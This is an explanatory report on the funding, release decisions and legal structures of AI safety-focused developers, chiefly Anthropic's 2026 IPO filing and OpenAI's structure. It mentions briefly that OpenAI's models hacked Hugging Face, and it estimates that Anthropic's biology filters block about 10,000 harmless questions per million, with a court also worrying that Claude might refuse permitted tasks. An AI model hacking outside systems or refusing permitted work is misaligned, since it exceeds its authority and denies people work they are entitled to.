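# How safety-focused AI organisations are funded, how they decide when to release, and what their legal structures change

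## What these organisations are and why they need so much money

A few organisations build or test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and say that safety is their main purpose. The two largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are San Francisco companies with paying customers and outside investors, and their founders gave them unusual legal structures to keep investors from having final control. Much smaller research institutes and testing groups, many of them charities, work in the same field. All of these organisations depend on other people's money, and observers disagree about how much that dependence affects decisions about releasing new models.

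OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Proposals for regulation use numerical thresholds to decide which developers to cover. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Google and Meta also train large models, but they can pay for them with advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on.

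Some companies postpone selling products. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced at the start that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than any human. OpenAI and Anthropic both began close to this position. When OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit arm, it had about 100 employees, planned to develop technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to find a way to earn a return once it had built safe general-purpose AI. According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company that postpones products still needs money, and all of it has to come from investors, who must wait for a return.

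Other groups don't train frontier models. METR, a non-profit, evaluates how safe the developers' systems are. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2025, is trying to design a different and more trustworthy kind of AI. In September 2026, the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* (2026). Some testers, such as the security firm Irregular, are for-profit and have developers among their customers.

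Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. Frazier (2025) explains in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that by 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations, even in the millions, could not pay for frontier models. They set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control, and have since changed the structure again. In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Time magazine reported in 2024 that one of the seven, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, which committed the organisation to developing powerful AI safely.

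### What it costs to train a model and to run one

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. A training run takes weeks or months, and the developer pays for it before having anything to sell. Running the model for users, known as serving, requires new computation for every answer. Developers usually measure this use in tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. The cost of serving therefore rises with use, while the cost of a training run is the same however many customers the model attracts. People in the industry call the chips, data centres and electricity used for training and serving "compute".

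Training bills have grown because models improve predictably as developers add computation and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, had come mostly from a 250-fold increase in computation. It expected the largest training runs to grow about 1,000-fold over the following five years. A developer that stops paying for growth on that scale soon falls behind the frontier.

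Until October 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess at these organisations' costs. That month, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down Anthropic's compute spending by use, though the figures for free access and training are the magazine's estimates.

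| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic earns more from serving Claude than it spends on serving it. About two-thirds of the company's compute goes to making the next model and to its own use of the current one, and this is the main reason it still made an operating loss over the half-year.

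AI companies also have to order compute long before they need it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead through compute commitments, which are contracts for years of computing that the buyer often has to pay for even if it goes unused. Its agreement with Amazon, for example, requires it to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036. Ordering too little is expensive as well. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute, and it blamed its operating loss for the quarter mainly on $5 billion of capacity that it had to buy at short notice and at higher prices, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). By then its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute, came to about $895 billion, or some thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

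Anthropic's S-1 shows that the company had used little of its investors' money by the end of June. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. The company's commitments are the most likely reason it raised so much. A supplier that reserves data centres for a customer until 2036 wants to see that the customer can pay, and revenue that grows fourteenfold in a year might also fall.

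No charity raises money on the scale these organisations need. Fortune's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019) took its headline from a prediction Altman made that October. For comparison, Fortune cited United Way, which described itself as the world's largest privately funded non-profit and raised $4.6 billion a year. Anthropic's compute bill for a single quarter of 2026 was more than twice United Way's annual total.

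### Testing before release

After training a model and before releasing it, a developer runs pre-deployment evaluations to test for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Testers might check whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, break into a company's network, or mislead the people supervising it. A model that fails at a task may still succeed with better tools, a different prompt or a hundred more tries, so a finding that it cannot do something is only as reliable as the effort to make it succeed. Thorough testing therefore requires staff, chips and time.

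Developers describe their testing in a system card, a report published with a model that covers its tests and safeguards. The developer chooses what to include. A safety framework is the developer's written policy on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. Under a typical rule, if a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will not release it until specified protections are in place. Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to make commitments of this sort. It would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and would let an outside organisation evaluate the models' capabilities and safety.

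Safety testing competes with sales for time and computing power. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that there is a clear economic advantage to "time in the market" with the best model, and that more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension". Anthropic's S-1 gives reason to think the tension also exists in practice. The company runs its compute as one pool for all purposes, and its customers want more than it has, so compute used for safety tests could otherwise have earned revenue.

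### Shareholders, directors and fiduciary duty

Shareholders each own part of a company. A share normally gives its holder a claim on the profits and a vote, and shareholders use their votes to elect directors. The directors form the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions but rarely runs the company day to day.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves. Whom the company serves depends on its legal form. An ordinary business corporation serves its shareholders, so a director who wants to hold back a profitable model to protect people outside the company has to explain why the delay is good for the company in the long run. The directors of a non-profit owe their loyalty to its purpose, and it has no shareholders who could object. OpenAI's 2019 arrangement applied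 the same priority to a business by having investors and employees sign documents accepting that the mission came before their returns.

### The argument for building at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic justify their spending in much the same way. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because policy work and advocacy would not be enough. AGI has no agreed definition, as Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI*, but OpenAI used the term for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

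Anthropic explained the reasons more fully in *Core views on AI safety*. Its founders thought that some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers working on weaker models could not study them. Some safety techniques also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Researchers need to learn how such techniques hold up as models grow, and if large models do prove very dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic argued in a footnote that renting access to other companies' models would not be enough, because examining a model's internal workings or retraining it requires developing the model in-house. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most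 capable models.

If safety work needs the strongest models, it needs billions of dollars for compute, and people who supply that much generally want a return. OpenAI said in 2019 that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. It offered its first investors up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. In a talk that STVP published as *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), an OpenAI speaker described a pure non-profit as preferable in a certain sense but gave the cost of data centres as the obstacle.

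It is hard to deny that some safety research needs large models, but the rest of this argument is weaker. The footnote about access describes what developers were willing to grant outsiders, which they could change. Outsiders can already study the inner workings of any model whose developer publishes its weights, though such models tend to trail the best. The argument also doesn't establish how much money is needed. It supports having a safety-minded developer near the frontier, and leaves open whether that developer has to lead or sell to millions of people. Anthropic did safety research on Claude in 2022 without selling it, but it probably could not have continued that way through several more generations of models, each far more expensive than the last.

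### The argument against

Anthropic anticipated the main objection in the same essay, writing that it had to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. It called the trade-off difficult. Its critics think this is what happened. They argue that when a new safety-minded developer hires talented people, attracts investment and releases a strong model, its rivals respond by spending more and releasing sooner. Anyone who distrusts the existing developers can also use the argument for starting a safety-focused one. OpenAI's founders did, and so did the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and each group added a competitor.

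In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) told the researchers he had trained that they should quit. He drew largely on his own experience, writing that he had believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved, and had assumed that others would fix the dangers in time. In a November interview with CBS News (2026), *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he called on companies, governments and employees to stop developing ever more capable systems. Benton (2026), who left Anthropic for METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* mainly that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Mowshowitz found the same pressure in Anthropic's S-1, which he read as saying that the company aims to use AI to speed up the building of better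 AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Defenders of these companies reply that the race would go on without them, with less careful people in front. The strength of that reply depends on how much the companies speed up the race, which nobody has measured. Anthropic's effect may well have been slight in 2022, when it was small and had not released its model. That is much harder to believe now that it has $17 billion in quarterly revenue and $895 billion in commitments. LawZero's alternative is also unproven. Its CAN$300 million is about what Anthropic spent on compute every two or three days in the third quarter of 2026. If some dangers do appear only at the frontier, LawZero will need either far more money or a frontier developer's cooperation to study them.

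### Who pays, who decides and who can overrule

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and its testers want another month, but a rival will release a similar model next week. Whether the developer waits depends partly on who funds it. Investors, cloud suppliers and customers each lose something different from a delay, and they differ in what they can do about it. The decision also depends on who judges when a model is ready. This is usually the company's own management, applying a safety framework that the company wrote and can rewrite.

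The organisations' unusual legal structures affect who can overrule that decision. At OpenAI a charity appoints the directors, and at Anthropic a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Legal powers of this kind can still fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff objected, and he got his job back five days later.

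## What each source of money requires in return

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its objection to Altman's dismissal carried weight because OpenAI needed its money and data centres. Other funders have the same informal influence beyond their contracts, since they can refuse to pay next time. They seldom need to mention release dates, because their terms determine how much a developer has to earn and how soon, and the developer earns most of that by selling access to new models.

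### Donations and venture capital

Donors to a charity get no shares or repayment. They can restrict a gift to one project, and the charity must then spend it there, but otherwise their main power is to stop giving. A non-profit such as LawZero loses no sales if it spends an extra month on a test, though it may want results to show before it next asks for funds.

Venture capital firms buy shares in young private companies. Most of these companies disappoint, so the firms need very large gains from the few that succeed. They usually ask for preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders get anything if the company is sold cheaply. They also tend to ask for regular financial reports and a veto over some decisions, such as issuing new shares that rank above their own. A venture fund normally has to repay its backers within about ten years, so the firm wants the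 company to list on a stock market or find a buyer before then.

Such rights don't usually extend to decisions about products. The pressure comes at the next funding round, when investors look at how fast the company has grown since the last one. A developer about to raise money therefore has a good reason to release its best model beforehand. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Of that, $15 billion came from large cloud companies that had promised it earlier, not from venture capital, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World's Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion*.

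### Convertible notes and the $104 billion loss

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If the company does well, the lender takes the shares. If it does badly, the lender can ask for repayment with interest, and ranks ahead of the shareholders in a bankruptcy. A developer that stopped growing might therefore have to repay investors it had expected to become shareholders.

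These notes also explain why Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about forty times its operating loss. The company had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, as The Tech Portal reports from the amended S-1 of 2 November. Its net loss was $23.29 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of the year.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion, with the right to convert the loan into shares at a price that values the company at $200 billion. If the company's value rises to $600 billion, the investor can convert the loan into shares worth about $3 billion. Under accounting rules, the company must then record a debt of about $3 billion and report the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company once the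 investor converts.

Anthropic's charges have grown along with its valuation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives them as $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. In that half-year Anthropic's business generated $3.9 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz, while the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. The net loss is almost useless as a guide to what Anthropic can afford. If a long delay lowered the company's valuation, Anthropic would record a profit under the same accounting rules on any notes investors still held.

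### Suppliers that invest

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both also sell it computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts Anthropic's minimum spending at $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, in addition to the $110 billion it owes Amazon.

Critics say these arrangements are circular because a cloud company buys shares in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the money on that company's data centres, and the cloud company reports the payment as revenue. The criticism is partly fair for the early investments, but Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon and Google more than five times what they have invested, so most of the money will have to come from elsewhere, ultimately from people who pay to use Claude.

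These investors have little formal power over releases. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and the company has no director or observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Their influence comes from the conditions on money they haven't yet paid. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a milestone in computing capacity. Google has promised a further $20 billion, subject to performance targets. Anthropic could hold back a model and still collect Amazon's instalments if it kept adding capacity. Google's money would be less secure in that case, because its targets include revenue.

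Of the terms Anthropic has published, those with the chipmaker Broadcom are the most detailed. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and may pay up to $42 billion of the rent in convertible notes rather than cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the contract, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*).

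If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, the debt would grow to $1.56 billion at 9%. At 13% it would grow to $1.90 billion, and the discount on conversion would give the holder $1.18 in shares for each dollar of debt. So a delay that pushed revenue below Broadcom's threshold would make borrowing more expensive when Anthropic had less income. Nobody outside the companies can work out how long the delay would have to be. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out Google's revenue targets, Amazon's capacity figures and several of the prices at which notes convert in the published contracts.

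If Anthropic delayed a release, its cloud suppliers could both lose and gain business. Anthropic would still pay them for compute, but they would lose some of the fees they take when their cloud customers buy Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer their own models, which might gain customers while Claude fell behind. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own products.

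### Customers

Customers have no say over when Anthropic releases a model, but many of them can leave immediately. Of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, about $3.8 billion came from customers who pay for what they use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A business that pays by the token can send its next request to another company's model, and its spending on Claude falls that day.

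Anthropic also relies on a few large customers and on other companies' sales channels. Its top five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in 2026. In the first half of that year, 48% of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters estimated that the three companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales in 2025.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that business use dips in summer. The slowdown suggests, but only weakly, that customers can move their spending quickly when a developer's models seem weaker than a rival's, since such fast growth was bound to slow at some point.

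When customers want more of Claude than Anthropic has the computing capacity to supply, a short delay in releasing a new model costs it less, because it can sell that capacity with the models it already has. But the shortage is also a reason to hurry, because a newer model may do the same work with less computing. Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency.

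### Debt

Lenders want interest and repayment on fixed dates. They gain nothing extra if the next model is a big success, so they have less reason than shareholders to want a risky release. They do want the borrower's revenue to be steady, and they can sue if it stops paying. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks. Mowshowitz notes that its bonds are rated BB+, one step below the investment grade that cautious investors look for.

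Other companies do much of the borrowing for Anthropic's benefit. In a typical deal, financiers set up a new company that borrows money to buy chips, rents them to Anthropic and repays the loan from the rent. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its S-1.

Broadcom also guarantees part of the newer loan. If Anthropic stops paying rent, the new company can sell the chips, and Broadcom covers any shortfall below 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $2.75 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

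Anthropic's rent is a fixed cost that a delay does not reduce. Anthropic also disclosed that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and restrict its use of the Broadcom notes to pay them, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

### Public shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO on record. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors.

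The banks that managed the IPO had an option to buy more shares, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that they had used it in full. This raised the public sale to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026), and the rest went to shareholders who had sold their shares in the offering.

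Anthropic does not have to repay public shareholders or pay them interest. They cannot outvote its founders, who control 50.1% of the general votes, or the trust that elects most of the directors. They can sell their shares and sue if the company misleads them. In one respect, Anthropic owes less in return for this money than for any other it has raised since it outgrew donations. Anthropic argued in its prospectus that money from the IPO could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and its sources of funding.

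A listed company faces pressure through its share price. It reports results every quarter, so a delay that reduces revenue soon becomes visible. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI released a stronger model first, analysts might judge Anthropic too slow and too safe, even if it had been right to wait. Anthropic's staff also have a stake in the price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days. Managers who announced a delay during those months might lower the price their colleagues could get for their shares.

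In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because a public benefit corporation has to weigh other interests against theirs. There was little sign of this in November, when investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer and the company priced them above the range it had advertised. But Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, and it is still unknown how these investors would view the listed company if it gave up sales for safety.

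The listing also made Anthropic disclose that it had put off training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The episode shows that Anthropic could bear a month's delay, but the decision to wait was easy because a stolen model would have hurt its business as well as the public.

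### How long could Anthropic delay a model?

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. With the $91.6 billion from the IPO and the $26 billion from the private placement, the total is about $249 billion, before fees and any spending since. Of its $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of that date. The $249 billion would cover those payments more than three times over, even without any revenue.

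A delay of a few months looks affordable on these figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current sales projected over a full year, rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. If Anthropic held back a model for three months, and its revenue stopped growing for that time before resuming October's pace, its annualised revenue would then be $30 billion lower than it would otherwise have been. A full year at that lower level would cost it about an eighth of its cash. The assumption that growth would stop is harsh, because existing models would probably keep attracting customers during the delay.

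A lasting halt to growth would be harder to withstand. The commitments due after the first year total about $826 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and much of this is due early. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic owes more than $450 billion by 2030. If that means the end of 2030, payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027. The table shows what would happen if revenue and all costs other than compute stayed at their third-quarter level.

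| Billions of dollars a year | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68 | 68 |
| Payments due under commitments | 70 | 117 |
| Other costs | 31 | 31 |
| Shortfall | 33 | 80 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would have about $216 billion left in September 2027 and would run out of money around mid-2030. In a podcast early in 2026, when the company had far less cash, Amodei said that misjudging the growth rate by a single year could bankrupt it.

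This calculation leaves out some things that would give Anthropic more time. It can cancel most of its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Some of its other agreements depend on suppliers delivering the capacity. It might also borrow more, sell more shares or rent out computers it doesn't need.

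The table omits other factors that would shorten the time. Revenue might fall during a long delay rather than stay flat, because many customers pay by use. Missed targets could cost Anthropic some of Google's money and raise the interest on Broadcom's notes, and a default could make years of rent due early. The table also assumes that Anthropic buys no computing capacity beyond its existing commitments, although it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter.

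Long before 2030, managers would also see customers and staff leaving for rivals, and might release the model for that reason. But Anthropic can't plausibly claim that it lacks the money to delay a release by a month or a quarter. If it cuts a test short by a few weeks, the more likely explanation is fear of losing ground to a competitor, or the terms of a contract that the public can't read.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

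Outsiders can't do the same calculation for OpenAI, because it has kept its draft filing with the securities regulator confidential and investors and the public don't have its full accounts. It has continued to raise money privately. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), and in November it raised another $11 billion at $1.25 trillion.

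In early June, Axios expected OpenAI to have published its filing by the time Anthropic priced its shares. OpenAI then delayed its listing, and it doesn't plan to sell shares to the public before 2027. Altman said the company delayed it to deal with safety concerns. OpenAI did have such concerns in 2026, when it paused some of its training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

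OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Tom's Hardware notes that Altman's announcement came amid widespread worries about an AI bubble. Technology shares fell in the weeks before Anthropic's listing, and Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion discussed in October. OpenAI can still find private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it loses little by waiting for a better market.

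Altman's explanation may be sincere, but the postponement is weak evidence that OpenAI will accept losses for the sake of safety, because a company can postpone a listing and still release models as fast as before. Staying private spares OpenAI from quarterly reports while it works on its safety problems. It also means OpenAI has not had to publish the kind of detail about its finances, contracts and training pauses that Anthropic disclosed in October.

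## When safety brings in revenue and when it costs revenue

Safety work can earn a developer money as well as cost it money. In late 2025, Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's commercial success followed from its goal of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster.

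Some kinds of safety plausibly bring in revenue. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions loses money if the model invents a refund policy, leaks an account number or obeys instructions a fraudster has hidden in an email. The bank notices these failures and will pay for a model that makes fewer of them. But it gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a virus, and it may lose a little if the filter also blocks harmless questions. Some research helps with both kinds of safety, since a developer that understands its model better can fix more of its faults, but customers have a reason to pay only for the part that benefits them.

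### What buyers seem to want

Businesses clearly like Claude. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. As a group, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. The reason isn't clear from these figures. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, which a company could have without any interest in safety.

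There is no reliable figure for how much revenue safety brings in, and surveys of buyers are of limited help. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025 and put Anthropic's share of business use at 32%, ahead of OpenAI's 25%. It found that buyers who changed models did so mainly for better performance. Performance can include reliability, so the survey is compatible with a weak version of Amodei's claim, but it provides no evidence that buyers pay to protect anyone but themselves.

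Anthropic made a more modest case to investors than Amodei made to Fortune. In a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026, it said the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that new model releases drive use and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Lawyers make such documents cautious, but a company with strong evidence that safety brings in revenue would have had good reason to include it.

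A reputation for safety probably helps more with hiring. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and over $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, so a few excellent recruits are worth a lot. Amodei wrote in a December essay that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He thinks those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit.

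### Safeguards that lose sales

Amodei has supplied much of the evidence that protecting outsiders costs money. In a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic, he listed choices he considered commercially costly. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

One of these choices concerns biology, where Anthropic wants its filters to miss almost no request that could help someone make a biological weapon, so they also block legitimate work. Suppose 10 in every million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter catches nearly all 10 but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless questions per million. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about Claude's restrictions and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Such advertising suggests that customers don't value this protection.

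Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries. Amodei said that Anthropic gave up significant short-term business by doing this, though he gave no figure, and that he knew of no other frontier developer with such a rule. The rule may also benefit Anthropic by making it harder for competitors to train their models on Claude's answers, though he said such copying is generally not a major commercial threat.

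Amodei has an obvious interest in making these sacrifices look large. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He also found that in its S-1, by contrast, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help defenders fix them or criminals exploit them. Anthropic had models this capable, which it calls Mythos-class, in February 2026. It offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems before such models were sold more widely. It made Mythos-class models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks.

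Some participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many the participants fixed, so the number alone is a poor measure of the benefit.

Amodei wrote that releasing Mythos to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Nobody has published a dollar estimate of the lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second. If a general release would have added 5% to second-quarter revenue, the delay cost Anthropic about $600 million that quarter. The true figure could be lower, because Anthropic was already short of computing capacity, or higher, if customers who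 wanted Mythos chose a competitor and stayed there.

Developers can also sell restricted access to a model. In December, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.2 to users it had vetted, and began offering it to American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. The consultancy Booz Allen reported that one analyst using Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which used to take a larger team several months. Customers will pay well to save that much time, and a developer that sells only to vetted security teams keeps some of the revenue while reducing the danger to everyone else.

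### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began because the department wanted to use Claude in ways that might harm other people. Anthropic was willing to work with the military. Amodei (2026), in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis.

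The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to the German broadcaster DW. The department objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do with technology it had bought.

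Amodei publicly refused to give way on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* puts the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract at $200 million. The order to contractors threatened far more revenue, because many large companies do some business with the military and might have had to give up Claude entirely.

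Anthropic sued in March, and its lawyer told the court that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing, Bloomberg's Metz reported. Finance chief Krishna Rao said hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from defence work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao estimated that the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions", depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's orders.

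#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. She also rejected the claim that Anthropic might secretly interfere with military systems, because it had no back door into them. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that its broad measures were "illegal and baseless", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

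A D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The law behind it covers suppliers that might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority took to include arranging or controlling how the product works. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse tasks the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

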